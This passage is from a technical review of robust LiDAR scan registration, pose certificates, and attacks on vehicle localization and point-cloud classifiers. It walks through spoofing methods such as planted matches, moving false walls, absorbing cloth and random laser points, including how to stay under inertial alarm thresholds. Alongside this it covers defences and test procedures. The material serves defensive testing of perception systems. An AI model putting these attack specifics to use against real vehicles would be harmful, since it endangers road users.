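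To get past the 50% limit, a system needs information beyond the matches. Yang and colleagues note that even when an adversary controls most of the matches, it may be feasible to list all the candidate poses. A solver could return both the shift supported by 60 matches and the one supported by 40, and the system could then use wheel odometry or an inertial sensor to choose between them. If the wheels have not turned, the 2 m shift is implausible. This helps only if the attacker can't also influence the other sensor.

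### How few true matches are enough

With random outliers, three exact matches determine the pose in principle, but finding them may take a very long search. In *Inlier Recovery for Robust Registration via Gram-Matrix Overlap* (May 2026), Wu, Khoo and Wang study how many true matches a fast method needs. They treat the task as a form of the planted clique problem, which is to find a fully connected group hidden in an otherwise random graph.

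In their noise model, each of n matches pairs two vectors with d coordinates. For a true match, the second vector is a rotation of the first, with no noise or shift. For a false match, the two vectors are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution. False matches are also independent of one another, so the model leaves out planted matches of the kind in the table.

The method computes the dot product of every pair of vectors within each set, then multiplies each dot product by the corresponding one from the other set. Rotation doesn't change dot products, so for two different true matches the result is a square, which averages d. If either match is false, the result averages zero. For each match, the method adds up the results with all the matches, including itself. The expected total is higher for a true match by d times (the number of true matches + 1), so a threshold can separate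 true matches from false ones if random variation is small enough.

Wu and colleagues prove that this identifies every match correctly, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, if the number of true matches is at least of the order of

√(d log n) + √(n log n).

When d grows in proportion to n, this comes to roughly √(n log n) true matches, ignoring constants. That is about 300 of 10,000 matches (3%), or 3,700 of a million (0.4%), so the tolerable share of outliers approaches 100% as n grows.

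The theorem does not apply to point clouds, because it requires d to grow at least as fast as log n, and a position always has three coordinates. The number it gives is sufficient for this method, but another method might need fewer.

Wu and colleagues tested shares of true matches from 55% to 90% on brain-imaging data with six features per point. In a run with 12,000 matches, 80% of them true, the method misclassified about 7%. These shares are far from the extreme case of a scan with 5% true matches, for which the evidence for the clique methods is much more relevant.

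## Checking that a pose estimate can be trusted

The planted shift of 2 m was wrong but fitted 60 of 100 matches almost perfectly, so small residuals are not enough reason to trust a pose. It helps to check separately whether the solver found the best solution to its optimisation problem, whether that solution is near the true pose, and whether the scene's geometry determines the pose at all. Software can often prove that a solution is the best one, but showing that it is near the true pose requires assumptions about the matches. If the geometry does not determine the pose, no solver can compensate for that.

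An optimality certificate proves that a computed pose is the best solution to the stated problem. Yang and colleagues call an algorithm certifiable if it attempts a hard problem and also gives conditions for checking whether it succeeded. RANSAC and ICP give no such conditions and can fail without warning.

### A lower bound that meets the cost

Nobody can try every pose, so the proof that an estimate is optimal uses a lower bound, a number that no pose's objective value can fall below. If the estimate's objective value equals the bound, no other pose can have a lower one.

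For example, suppose the unknown is a unit vector x = (x₁, x₂) and the cost is x₁² + 3x₂². Because x₁² + x₂² = 1, the cost equals 1 + 2x₂², which is never below 1. The candidate (1, 0) costs exactly 1, so it is optimal. In matrix terms, the cost is xᵀCx, where C has 1 and 3 on its diagonal. Subtracting the candidate's cost from both diagonal entries leaves 0 and 2. Neither is negative, which certifies that the candidate is optimal. The candidate (0, 1) costs 3, and a local solver could stop there because the slope is zero. Subtracting 3 leaves −2 and 0, and the negative entry means this candidate gets no certificate.

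Pose problems have more unknowns and constraints, but many can take the same form:

minimise xᵀCx subject to xᵀAᵢx = bᵢ for every constraint i.

A semidefinite relaxation replaces the products of unknowns, xxᵀ, with a matrix X, which makes the cost and constraints linear in X. The relaxation requires X to have no negative eigenvalues but no longer requires it to equal xxᵀ for some vector x. Dropping a requirement can't raise the minimum, so the relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the original one. The relaxed problem is also convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a local minimum.

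Truncated least squares fits this form if each match i has an extra unknown ωᵢ that must satisfy ωᵢ² = ωᵢ, which allows only 0 and 1. Match i then adds ωᵢrᵢ²/β² + (1 − ωᵢ) to the objective, which equals rᵢ²/β² when ωᵢ = 1 and a fixed penalty of 1 when ωᵢ = 0.

If a candidate pose has an objective value of 46 and the lower bound is 44, the candidate is at most 2 above the minimum. This gap may mean that the solver missed the best pose, or that the relaxation is too loose to prove the candidate is the best. In *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, Carlone (2022) suggests that a robot could trust a certified estimate and discard an uncertified one, or at least treat it more cautiously.

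The planted matches show that a certified estimate can still be wrong. Suppose each match that fits a pose has a squared residual of 0.1β² and so costs 0.1, while every other match costs 1. The true pose fits 40 matches and costs 40 × 0.1 + 60 = 64, while the planted pose fits 60 and costs 60 × 0.1 + 40 = 46. If the relaxation is tight, its bound is 46 and the certificate correctly proves that the planted pose is optimal. If another solver returned the true pose, the same check would find a gap of 18 and would not certify it.

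These certificates take a lot of computation because the matrix grows quickly. Higher-order relaxations are tighter but larger. With 100 unknowns, the full matrix has 5,151 rows at order 2 and about 4.6 million at order 4. Order 2 is often tight in practice, and solvers exploit the matrix's structure to shrink it. Even so, *Following a Unique Path* (Holmes, Goudar and Barfoot, 2026) reports that an existing method that certifies matches and pose together takes about 12 seconds for about 200 matches. TEASER++ computes a rotation quickly and certifies it in a separate step, so the millisecond run times quoted for it may not include the certificate.

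### Proof by elimination

Branch and bound proves optimality by ruling out every other region of poses. Lian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DC-Reg*, describe a typical loop:

1. Compute a lower bound on the cost within each box of poses.
2. Compute the actual cost of one pose per box, and remember the best pose so far.
3. Delete every box whose bound is not below the best cost by more than a chosen tolerance.
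4. Stop if no boxes remain. Otherwise, cut the box with the lowest bound in half along its longest edge and repeat.

In the planted example, suppose the search covers shifts from −4 m to 4 m in three ranges. Between −4 m and −1 m, no match fits, so the bound is 100. Between −1 m and 1 m, the 60 planted matches can't fit, so the bound is 60. Between 1 m and 4 m, the 40 true matches can't fit, so the bound is 40. When the search tries a shift of 2 m and finds a cost of 46, it deletes the first two ranges because their bounds exceed 46, including the one that contains the true shift.

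The time each step takes depends on how the solver computes the bounds. Lian and colleagues bound the objective from below with a concave function, which always has its minimum at a corner of the box, so the solver only has to check the corners. A box of 3D shifts has 8 corners, but a general linear distortion plus a shift in 3D has 12 unknowns and therefore 4,096 corners, and the solver must solve a matching problem at each one. In their tests on 2D shapes, the solver usually took 1 to 10 seconds, and about 100 seconds with many outliers or large hidden parts. In the worst case, the run time of branch and bound grows exponentially.

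For 3D scans, their method finds the shift first and then the rotation, so, like TEASER, it does not guarantee the best overall pose. It also fits a preset number of matches, so its answer is optimal only for that number.

### Certifying the matches first

Holmes and colleagues published a much faster certifier, CP-Cert, in September 2026. Their pipeline also works in two stages. It first selects a set of consistent matches and certifies that choice, then computes a pose from those matches and certifies the pose.

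The selection is a weighted version of the maximum clique problem. For each pair of matches, let δ be the difference between the distance separating their points in one scan and the corresponding distance in the other. The edge between the two matches has weight exp(−δ²/2σ²), where σ reflects the expected noise, but there is no edge if the difference exceeds a cut-off. A group's score is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of weights, with 1s on the diagonal. If k matches agree exactly, every weight is 1 and the score is k.

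A local solver finds a candidate group, and CP-Cert searches for the matrix that proves it optimal. In the two-number example, subtracting the cost gave that matrix directly. In larger problems, the extra constraints that make a relaxation tight often allow infinitely many versions of the matrix, and simple linear algebra can't identify a valid one. CP-Cert moves the candidate slightly away from the edge of the allowed region and follows a path back towards the edge. Each point on this path determines one version of the matrix, and the algorithm stops when one passes the test. If the path leads away from the candidate, CP-Cert reports failure.

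In simulations with 200 matches, this took about 0.1 seconds, typically 100 to 1,000 times faster than solving the relaxation from scratch. The time grows with the cube of the number of matches. On recordings from a stereo camera in a machine hall, with averages of 278 to 414 matches, certifying the selection took 0.35 to 0.98 seconds when it succeeded and 2.0 to 4.6 seconds when it failed. Certifying the pose took under 2 milliseconds. CP-Cert certified about 94% of the selections and all of the poses. Only 16% to 21% of these matches were false, so the results are weak evidence of how CP-Cert would perform on scans with 95% outliers. To keep up with a LiDAR that scans ten times a second, it would also need to use fewer matches or check only occasionally.

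Holmes and colleagues caution that the two certificates are "not equivalent to certifying the entire outlier-robust pointcloud-registration problem outright". Even when both certificates hold, a different selection could lead to a better pose under a joint cost.

They also describe the selected matches as "certified to be correct", which is more than they prove. In one of their experiments, half of the 100 matches were false. When they set σ and the cut-off to at least 30 times the values that suited the noise, the globally optimal selection contained all 100 matches. A certificate for that selection would be valid even though half of the matches are wrong.

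In the planted example, the exact scores are 60 for the planted group and 40 for the true one, so the certificate again goes to the planted group. The weights can even help an attacker. If the distances between noisy true matches typically differ by σ, their weights are about 0.61, and 40 of them score only about 24.7. A group of 25 planted matches that agree exactly would score higher, at 25. False laser points scatter too much to agree exactly, but someone who can edit the scan data could plant matches that do.

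### When the best solution is near the truth

Bounding the error itself requires the matches to meet conditions that Carlone calls an estimation contract. His simplest contract applies to a solver that has found the largest set of matches within a noise bound β. Like TEASER's guarantee against planted matches, it requires at least (n + 3)/2 of n matches to be true, or 52 of 100, and no three of the true matches may lie in a line. It also allows for noise, which TEASER's guarantee does not.

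The proof works by counting. If 60 of 100 matches are true, the largest consistent set also contains at least 60. Only 40 matches are false, so at least 20 in that set must be true. Both the true pose and the estimate fit these true matches to within β, so the two poses place each of their points at most 2β apart. If the rotation is known, the estimated shift is therefore wrong by at most 2β. This limit is 10 cm for a noise bound of 5 cm, but 90 cm for the 45 cm threshold that Lee and colleagues tuned for KITTI.

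For truncated least squares, the number of true matches must also exceed half the total by a margin that grows with their residuals. If m of 100 matches are true and each has a squared residual of 0.1, then m must be at least 51.5 + 0.1m, so at least 58 must be true. The planted example has only 40 true matches, so the contract's guarantee does not apply to it.

The condition about lines matters on real streets. Suppose 60 of 100 matches are true, but 30 of those lie along a straight kerb. Rotating the scan about the kerb leaves these 30 in place. If an attacker makes the other 40 matches agree with such a rotation, the false pose fits 70 matches and the true pose fits only 60. The solver then returns the wrong pose with a valid certificate, even though most of the matches are true.

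For a full pose, the bound with k shared true matches is

error ≤ 2β√k / s,

where s measures how strongly the matches respond to the pose change that affects them least. Because the formula treats all nine entries of the rotation matrix as independent, s is zero when all the matches lie in one plane, even though three points not in a line fix a pose. It therefore gives no bound for matches on a single wall.

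The bound is also hard to use while a robot is running, because the true matches among those selected are unknown. Carlone tested it on pure rotation with 50 matches. The actual errors stayed below 1 degree, but the computable version of the bound, which takes the worst case over groups of five selected matches, was weaker than the trivial limit on how far apart two rotations can be.

Other contracts in the same work don't require a certificate, but they are either very weak or restrictive. With 90% true matches, one limits the rotation error to the equivalent of about 16 degrees. Another applied only when fewer than about 0.5% of the matches were false. These results are more useful for deciding how reliable a descriptor's matches must be than for deciding whether to trust a particular pose.

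### Returning several poses

Carlone adapts a method from robust statistics to the case where most matches may be false and the false ones may agree with one another. The method returns a list of poses, at least one of which is close to the true pose with high probability. The user has to supply the share of true matches.

The relaxation spreads weight over all consistent groups of the required size instead of choosing one. With a required share of 40%, the 40 true matches form one such group, and the 60 planted matches contain many others. The solution that minimizes the objective gives every match a weight of 0.4. The method then draws matches in proportion to their weights and adds the pose associated with each to the list. Each draw has a 40% chance of giving the true shift of 0 and a 60% chance of giving 2 m, so the chance that a list of 25 misses the true shift is 0.6²⁵, or about 3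 in a million.

The list of estimates gets longer as true matches become rarer. In Carlone's example setting, its length is 10 divided by the share of true matches, so a 5% share gives 200 entries, many of them probably near-duplicates. The formal guarantee requires conditions on the true matches and often a relaxation that is too large to solve. A smaller relaxation worked well in his rotation experiments, and it recovered several motions when different groups of matches followed different motions. This could separate a lorry's motion from that of the street, but another sensor is still needed to identify which motion is the vehicle's own.

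### Scenes that leave the pose open

A pose estimate can be wrong even when every match is correct. Suppose ten correct matches all lie on one small object, typically 0.5 m from its centre, with 5 cm of noise in each direction. The estimated heading then has a standard deviation of 0.05/(0.5 × √10) radians, or 1.8 degrees. An error of that size misplaces a point 50 m beyond the object by about 1.6 m. The residuals stay small because the matches are too close together to show the error.

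In a straight, smooth tunnel, a scan can slide forward and still fit the walls. True matches between points would fix its position, but the software can't identify them because each stretch of wall looks like the next. Many versions of ICP instead measure each point's distance to a small plane on the other scan, along that plane's normal. Squaring each normal's component in a given direction and adding the squares shows how strongly the points fix the position in that direction. With 1,000 points around a round tunnel, this sum is about 500 in each direction across the tunnel and should be zero along it.

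Noise can hide this zero. If the estimated normals are off by 1.8 degrees, as in the earlier calculation for a wall, the sum along the tunnel is about 1. The usual uncertainty formula, range noise divided by the square root of the sum, then gives 2 cm/√1 = 2 cm, which looks acceptable. But if ICP starts by assuming no movement, it would probably estimate that the vehicle had barely moved. At 60 km/h, that is an error of 1.7 m per scan. A useful test must therefore compare the sum in the weakest direction with the sum that noise alone would produce.

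A few doors or signs that face along the tunnel can restore the missing information. Twenty such points raise the sum to about 21, but the forward position then depends almost entirely on them. An attacker who controls a dozen of these points and keeps them consistent with each other could outweigh the other eight, even though the dozen make up only about 1% of the scan.

Forests present a different problem because similar groups of trees occur in many places. *DTIF* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these repeated trunk layouts lead to false matches. It also cites research in which the pose stayed poorly determined after wrong matches were removed, for example when scans overlapped little or came from very different viewpoints. In a plantation with 10 rows of 10 trees, a shift of one row still aligns 90 of the 100 trunks. Returning several poses helps when the possible positions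 are separate, as they are here, but in a tunnel they form a continuous range.

The DTIF method joins neighbouring trunks into triangles and compares the triangles' side lengths and the trunks' radii. It relies on maps that an inertial system has levelled, so it only has to estimate a rotation about the vertical axis and a translation. In principle, two matches are then enough if there is some horizontal distance between them. But an error in the levelling carries over into the pose, and a tilt of 1 degree raises or lowers a point 50 m away by 0.9 m.

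### Checks to run on an estimate

A system can run the faster checks on every scan and reserve certificates for decisions that allow more time, such as adding a scan to a map. Counting the supporting matches can show that the worst-case guarantee doesn't apply, but not that it does. If the largest consistent set contains fewer than 52 of the 100 matches, there can't be the 52 true matches the guarantee requires, but the planted set contains 60 matches and so passes this check.

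A more informative check is to remove the matches that support the estimate and solve again. If the remaining matches are false and random, only tiny groups of them should agree on a pose, but in the planted example 40 of them agree on a shift of 0.

| Check | What failure looks like | What a pass does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the cost with a lower bound | A gap remains or the certifier runs out of time; the pose may still be the best one | A planted group that outnumbers the true matches |
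| Count the supporting matches | Fewer than (n + 3)/2, so safety depends on false matches not agreeing | A false majority |
| Remove the supporting matches and solve again | A second large group with another pose, from an attack, a moving lorry or a symmetrical room | A true group too small to notice |
| Measure how well the scene fixes each direction of movement and rotation | One direction is no stronger than noise would make it | A repeated layout that fits in several places |
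| Restart ICP from poses 1 or 2 m away | The result stays near each new start (tunnel) or jumps between fixed positions (plantation) | An error that every start leads to |
| Compare with wheels or an inertial sensor | A jump that the other sensor did not measure, such as 2 m while the wheels stood still | Errors within the other sensor's own drift, or an attack on both |

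## Testing scan matching and localization under attack

A vehicle that finds its position by registering LiDAR scans must be accurate to a few decimetres. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) cites margins of 0.29 m on local roads and 0.74 m on highways before a car touches the lane line. Iterative closest point (ICP), one of the most widely used registration methods, works without descriptors, so an attacker can mislead it by placing a false surface close to a true one and doesn't have to plant convincing matches.

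### How ICP works and how small shifts pull it

ICP aligns a scan with a map in five steps:

1. Start from an initial pose, typically the previous pose plus the expected movement.
2. Place the scan at that pose and pair each of its points with the nearest map point.
3. Discard pairs that are farther apart than a set match distance.
4. Compute the small pose change that best closes the remaining gaps.
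5. Apply the change and repeat from step 2 until it becomes negligible.

In the point-to-plane version, step 4 only counts gaps along the surface normal. If scan point p belongs with map point q, and n is the normal at q, then a shift t and a small rotation φ should satisfy

n · (q − p) = n · (t + φ × p).

Each pair gives one such equation, and least squares finds the six unknowns that fit them best.

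Shifting points a short distance can do more harm than shifting them a long way, because step 2 does not account for which physical spot a point came from. If an attacker moves part of a wall back by 30 cm, its points still pair with the true wall in the map. A shift of several metres would fail because step 3 would discard the pairs.

For example, suppose that on a smooth street, as in the tunnel, only 60 of 1,000 points, those on surfaces that face along the road, fix the forward position. If 40 of those 60 points move forward by 30 cm, the estimated position moves by 40/60 × 30 = 20 cm, although only 4% of the scan has changed. If each of the 40 moved forward or backward at random, the error would typically be about 3 cm.

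Laconte, Lisus and Barfoot (2023), in *Toward Certifying Maps for Safe Registration-based Localization Under Adverse Conditions*, derived a formula for the worst case. The error in any one pose component is a weighted sum of the measurement errors. The worst attack gives every corrupted measurement the largest error that survives the match distance d, with whichever sign adds to the total. The result is

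worst error = |error from noise on the clean points| + d · Σ|hₖ|,

where hₖ is the weight of corrupted measurement k. In the street example every weight is 1/60. Real patterns are less obvious, because pushing a whole wall in one direction may turn the scan instead of shifting it. The worst pattern pushes different parts of the wall in different ways so that the turns cancel.

Laconte and colleagues used the formula to compute how much of a scan can be corrupted before the chance of an error above 20 cm exceeds 1%. With a match distance of 30 cm, the limit was about 20% on small streets with many houses but only 6.5% at a large junction. For comparison, an 80-degree laser window covers 22% of the horizontal view. The formula treats ICP as a single step with known pairs, so they checked it against ordinary ICP on 250 simulated scans. It usually overestimated the error, and when it underestimated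 it, the difference was a matter of centimetres. The formula is therefore useful for finding weak places on a map, but it does not guarantee an upper bound on the error.

A laser can only move points along their beams, but this barely restricts the attack, since point-to-plane ICP ignores movement along the surface. Where a beam meets a wall at 60 degrees from the normal, a 60 cm shift along the beam has the same effect as a 30 cm shift along the normal. Poor timing is a bigger obstacle, because it makes the false points jump between scans. Sato and colleagues measured a 35 cm jump on the VLP-16, which would often carry the points past a 30 cm match distance.

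### How errors accumulate

When the software registers every scan to a fixed map, an error in one pose does not necessarily carry over to the next. But ICP starts from the previous pose, and Laconte and colleagues warn that a run of bad solutions can make the starting points progressively worse. Once the starting point is too far off, ICP no longer pairs real surfaces in the scan with their counterparts in the map, and even clean scans may not correct the estimate.

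Without a map, the software estimates position by adding up the movements between scans, a method called odometry, so every error stays in the total. A bias of 5 cm per scan at ten scans a second grows to 1.5 m in three seconds. A single heading error of 1 degree puts the estimate 1.7 m to the side after another 100 m of travel, even if all later scans are clean.

Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) builds its own map from the scans as it goes. A scan with a wrong pose distorts the map, and SLAM then matches later scans to the distorted map. The software can repair this through loop closure, in which it recognises a place from earlier in the drive and spreads the accumulated error over the route. Loop closure can't help on a one-way trip because the vehicle never returns to an earlier place.

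### Four attacks, in simulation and on hardware

Four studies measured the position errors caused by attackers with very different capabilities. *Prepared for the Worst* (Zhang, Laconte and colleagues, 2024) searched for the most damaging way to shift every point in a scan. *DisorientLiDAR* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) hid the regions that matching relies on. *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM* (Fukunaga and Sugawara, 2024) added points at random ranges. D-SLAMSpoof (Nagata and colleagues, March 2026) added a moving wall.

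| Study | Target | Access | Budget | Setting | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ICP against a map | Full control of scan data, gradients of ICP | About 1 m per point | Simulation on recorded scans | 1.86 m on average, 3 to 5 m at the worst places |
| Lao and colleagues | Two learned registration networks | Copy of the network, known route | Up to 10 regions, each up to 3 m wide | Simulation on recorded scans | 0.54 m and 0.68 m on average |
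| Lao and colleagues | Map matching in Autoware, with GPS and inertial sensor | Known route and software | 6 regions | Simulation | 0.28 m, then 0.5 m |
| Lao and colleagues | One of the two networks | Cloth at the roadside | 1 region | Hardware, on a road | 5.95 m in one chosen scan pair |
| Fukunaga and Sugawara | SLAM without GPS or inertial sensor | Line of sight | Random points during 5 m of driving | Simulation, with point counts from hardware | 5 m after a further 125 m or so |
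| Nagata and colleagues | Three localization programs, two with an inertial sensor | Known route and scan pattern | False wall across 80 degrees | Simulation | At least 3 m in 87.2% of runs |
| Nagata and colleagues | The same three programs | The same | False wall | Hardware, indoors | At least 3 m in nearly 100% of runs |

Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to shift the points in a scan, rewarding the position error that ICP makes on the shifted copy and penalising shifts beyond the bound. On 32 km of recorded driving, some of it in snow and rain, the average error rose from 0.07 m on clean scans to 1.86 m on the altered ones. Much of this rise is unavoidable, because moving the entire scan by one common shift already gave an error of 1.16 m, and such a shift cannot be detected from the scan alone.

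The error can exceed the shift because ICP combines constraints from different surfaces. Suppose the only two walls in view stand at right angles to each other, each at 45 degrees to the road. If each wall moves 1 m along its own normal, the only position that satisfies both constraints is 1.41 m down the road from the true position.

The search by Zhang and colleagues excluded runs in which ICP did not converge, and it attacked single scans without odometry. Such a search also gives only a lower limit on the worst error, so a low result does not prove that a place is safe. The network found larger errors than the formula by Laconte and colleagues in places with irregular surfaces, but smaller ones beside buildings, so a tester can run both and keep the larger value.

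DisorientLiDAR needs no laser because it hides parts of the scene under cloth that absorbs the LiDAR's infrared light. To choose what to cover, the attacker runs a copy of the victim's network on a scan of the road and ranks regions by how much they contribute to the pose estimate. The attack excludes regions more than 3 m above the ground or in the vehicle's path. Of the two networks tested, D3Feat depends on a few confident key points and got steadily worse as they disappeared. GeoTransformer matches patches across the whole scan, and only many large cloths weakened it, reducing the share of scan pairs aligned to within 0.3 m and 0.5 degrees from 94% to 79%.

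The 5.95 m error on hardware is not typical, because Lao and colleagues first searched their recording for a scan pair that was easy to break. They also used a network trained on scans from a 64-beam sensor on scans from a 16-beam one. The result does show that a single cloth can cause a large error somewhere on a route. The network estimated almost no movement while the vehicle kept driving, and comparing that estimate with the wheel speed would expose the error.

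Fukunaga and Sugawara used hardware only to count false points. Their laser injected about 67 · e^(−0.063r) points per scan at a distance of r metres, or 36 at 10 m and 5 at 40 m. In their simulation, the laser hit the car from behind, outside the area that an object detector monitors. The map's horizontal layout stayed nearly intact because it was constrained by buildings. The vertical direction was poorly constrained because the software removes road points before matching and there are no points from the sky, so a 5-degree downhill slope became almost flat in the map. The position estimate began to drift sideways only after the laser was off.

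The car was 25 to 30 m from the laser in that run, where the formula gives only 10 to 13 false points per scan. If the simulation used those counts, a 5 m error from so few points is surprising, and the SLAM program may have been close to failing even without the attack. Any repeat of the test should include several runs with no attack. Fukunaga and Sugawara tested only one scene and leave a flat road and a full real-world trial to future work.

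False walls worked mainly in open places before D-SLAMSpoof (2025), which used a wall that curves around the sensor. In an outdoor test, this wall shifted the position estimates of three localization programs by 2.8 to 4.8 m, and erasing points shifted them by 4.2 to 8.4 m. However, the researchers had limited the sensor's range to 50 m, which removed distant landmarks.

The 2026 version changes the wall's shape and moves it towards or away from the vehicle. A curved wall has normals that point in many directions, so parts of its pull cancel, while a flat wall or a right-angled corner concentrates the pull. ICP pairs the moving wall with its position one scan earlier, so the wall's movement causes an error in the vehicle's estimated motion. A wall that moves too fast drops out in step 3, so the most damaging speed is the match distance divided by the time between scans. For a match distance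 of 1 m and ten scans a second, this is 10 m/s. In simulation, the error peaked at 9.8 m/s for a match distance of 1 m and at 4.9 m/s for 0.5 m.

In the same feature-rich simulated scenes, a static curved wall succeeded in only 22.8% of runs. The hardware result of "nearly 100%" comes from 100 runs that reprocessed the same recordings with different random seeds, so it shows only that the damage was repeatable on those recordings. All of them were made indoors with a VLP-16, which lacks timing randomisation. Two of the three programs already combined LiDAR with an inertial sensor, so adding an inertial sensor is not a sufficient defence.

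### What an inertial sensor can catch

Nagata and colleagues published a defence, ISD-SLAM, along with the attack. It compares the LiDAR's estimate of motion with dead reckoning, which adds up readings from inertial sensors or wheels and is immune to lasers. The alarm depends on

D = w₁ · (orientation error) + w₂ · (speed error).

When D exceeds a threshold, the system discards the LiDAR pose and continues on dead reckoning. After the attack, it restarts SLAM and joins the new track to the old one. In simulation, 96% of alarms were correct and the system caught 97% of the spoofing errors. The test scenes differed from those used for tuning, but the attack was the fast version, designed to cause the largest error. A slower attack is a harder test because dead reckoning also drifts.

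USAFA ECE's *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation* explains that a constant accelerometer bias b causes a speed error of bt and a position error of ½bt² after time t. With its example bias of 0.02 m/s², the speed is off by 0.2 m/s and the position by 1 m after 10 seconds, and the position error reaches 36 m after a minute. With the typical biases in VectorNav's *What is an INS*, the position error passes the 0.29 m lane margin in 2.4 seconds for a consumer-grade accelerometer and in 24 seconds for a more accurate tactical-grade one. Errors in tilt and heading shorten both times.

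Sensors on the wheels slow the drift but do not remove it. *Pure Inertial Navigation in Challenging Environments* (2026) reports a position error of 11.37 m, or 2.4% of the distance travelled, for inertial sensors on two wheels and the chassis. At that rate, dead reckoning is off by 0.29 m after 12 m. Over any longer stretch, a difference of that size between the two position estimates could come from an attack or from ordinary drift.

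The alarm threshold must be higher than the drift, and an attacker can stay below that threshold. If the alarm goes off at a speed difference of 0.5 m/s, an attack that adds 0.4 m/s crosses the 0.29 m margin in 0.7 seconds and reaches 3 m in 7.5 seconds without triggering it.

Slow turns are even harder to detect. ISD-SLAM bases its orientation error on the cosine of the angle between the two motion estimates, and the cosine hardly changes at small angles. A 5-degree difference lowers the cosine by only 0.4% but displaces the estimate by 8.7 m over 100 m. The sideways drift in the random-spoofing study corresponds to about 2.3 degrees, which lowers the cosine by less than 0.1%, so ISD-SLAM would probably have missed it. Basing the error on the angle itself would help detect such drift.

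The restart can add its own error because the system assumes constant velocity when it estimates the movement between detection and restart. If that interval lasts 3 seconds and the car brakes at 3 m/s², the new track starts 13.5 m too far ahead.

A builder can narrow these gaps by comparing the two estimates over several intervals, such as 1, 10 and 60 seconds, and setting a threshold for each based on the drift in clean drives. Slow errors also require an absolute reference, such as GPS. In the Autoware simulation, GPS gradually brought the vehicle back to its path after it left the attacked area.

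### A test procedure

The result depends largely on the choice of scenes. The 2025 SLAMSpoof study scores each place on a route by how strongly each point constrains the pose in its least constrained direction, and by whether the important points lie within one 80-degree window. In simulation with a false wall, one program's error rose from 0.6 m in the lowest-scoring group of scenes to 16.7 m in the highest-scoring group. A test should include the highest-scoring places, which are often junctions, car parks and roads with a wall on one side. It should also include a built-up street for the moving-wall attack, and both a slope and a flat road for the random-point attack.

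The attacker's position matters just as much. In the same study, placing the device at the ten highest-scoring points of the route gave errors of about 0.4 m, less than random placement gave. Placing it in line with the surfaces the matching relied on gave errors of 11 to 14 m. The test should run the moving wall at the most damaging speed and at several lower speeds, in case the inertial check detects only the fastest.

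For each run, the tester should record the sideways, forward, vertical and heading errors separately, and continue for at least 100 m after the attack ends. The tester should report the worst error as well as the average. When Nagata and colleagues placed a point-erasing device at random 200 times, the average error was 1.1 m with a standard deviation of 3.0 m, which means that most runs had small errors and a few had very large ones. The share of runs with errors above 0.29 m or 0.74 m is easier to act on than the average or the standard deviation. Runs in which the software fails to converge should count as failures.

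Residuals reveal some of these failures, but usually not when combined over the whole scan. In the street example, the 20 clean points end up 20 cm to one side of the map and the 40 false points 10 cm to the other. With 10 cm of noise on every point, the root-mean-square residual of the whole scan rises only from 10.0 to 10.6 cm. The mean residual of the 20 clean points, however, is 20 cm, nine times its expected scatter. Software should therefore average signed residuals by direction and by surface. If the attacker moves all 60 points, the residuals return to normal even though the position is 30 cm off.

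Only the other sensors can then provide evidence of an attack, and each attack produces a mismatch with a different one. A moving wall produces a sudden speed that doesn't match the wheel measurements. Hidden landmarks can make the vehicle appear to stand still. After random spoofing, later scans may fit the distorted map well, but the map's slope differs from the tilt sensor's reading. The tester should log how long each mismatch takes to trigger an alarm and how far the position estimate has shifted by then.

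## Testing classifiers and object detectors with corrupted and adversarial scans

Besides estimating its position, a vehicle has to recognise what is around it, usually with a neural network. A classifier takes the points of one object and outputs a label. An object detector takes a whole scan and outputs labelled boxes, each with a confidence score. Researchers developed most digital attacks for classifiers first and later adapted them to detectors.

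### What taking the maximum does

Max pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature across the cloud. *PointNet* (2016), the paper that introduced the network, writes this in two steps:

u = max h(xᵢ), output = γ(u).

Here h(xᵢ) is the list of K feature values for point i, u holds the K maxima, and γ turns them into class scores. In the robustness tests, K was 1,024.

The paper proves that at most K critical points determine the output. Random deletion removes some of them, but a neighbouring point usually has nearly the same feature values, so the output changes little. In the paper's test, deleting half the points lowered accuracy by 3.8% when they were chosen at random and by 2.4% when the remaining points were evenly spread.

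An added point can have a much larger effect. Suppose four features have maxima of 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and a false point has the values 0.9, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.8. It sets three of the four features. With 1,024 features, one point could set hundreds. The true points can't correct this, because smaller values never lower a maximum. If the network averaged the features instead, one false point among 1,024 true ones would move each feature by only about a thousandth of the difference. But in the paper's comparison on clean objects, averaging scored 83.8% and the maximum 87.1%, so designers have a reason to accept the weakness.

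The maximum has the same breakdown point as the mean, 1/n, if feature values can grow without limit. Scaling each object into a ball of radius 1 bounds the values, but if the cloud already contains a false point at three times the object's radius, scaling shrinks the object to a third of the size it would otherwise have.

All of these results depend partly on the training data. The same paper reports more than 80% accuracy with 20% outliers for networks trained on clouds with outliers. The PointNet that Alonso and colleagues trained only on clean clouds was less accurate than that with about 1% outliers and some noise.

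### Natural corruption first

It makes sense to test a network on natural corruption before testing it on attacks. Every vehicle encounters fog and missing returns, the tests need no access to the network's gradients, and a network that fails them needs better training before anyone studies its worst case. However, passing these tests is only weak evidence that a network can withstand attacks.

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ModelNet40-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the test objects of ModelNet40, a set of clean computer models in 40 classes. Five corruptions change the density, for example by occlusion, which hides the far side of an object, or by cutting out clusters of points. Five add noise, including random background points in the box around the object, and five transform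 the shape, including rotations of up to 15 degrees. On the corrupted objects, the average error of six networks was about three times their error on clean ones. Occlusion, rotation and background points were hardest for most of the networks.

For the two occlusion corruptions, the five severity levels are five viewing angles, because the researchers found severity hard to define. A trend from level 1 to level 5 therefore doesn't show the effect of increasing occlusion. The researchers also left out shifts and changes of scale, reasoning that normalisation undoes them. On a road, that assumes the software has already separated the object from its surroundings.

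*Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022) introduced ModelNet-C, a benchmark with nearly the same name as ModelNet40-C. It has seven corruptions and forbids training on similar ones, while ModelNet40-C allows this if researchers disclose it. Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

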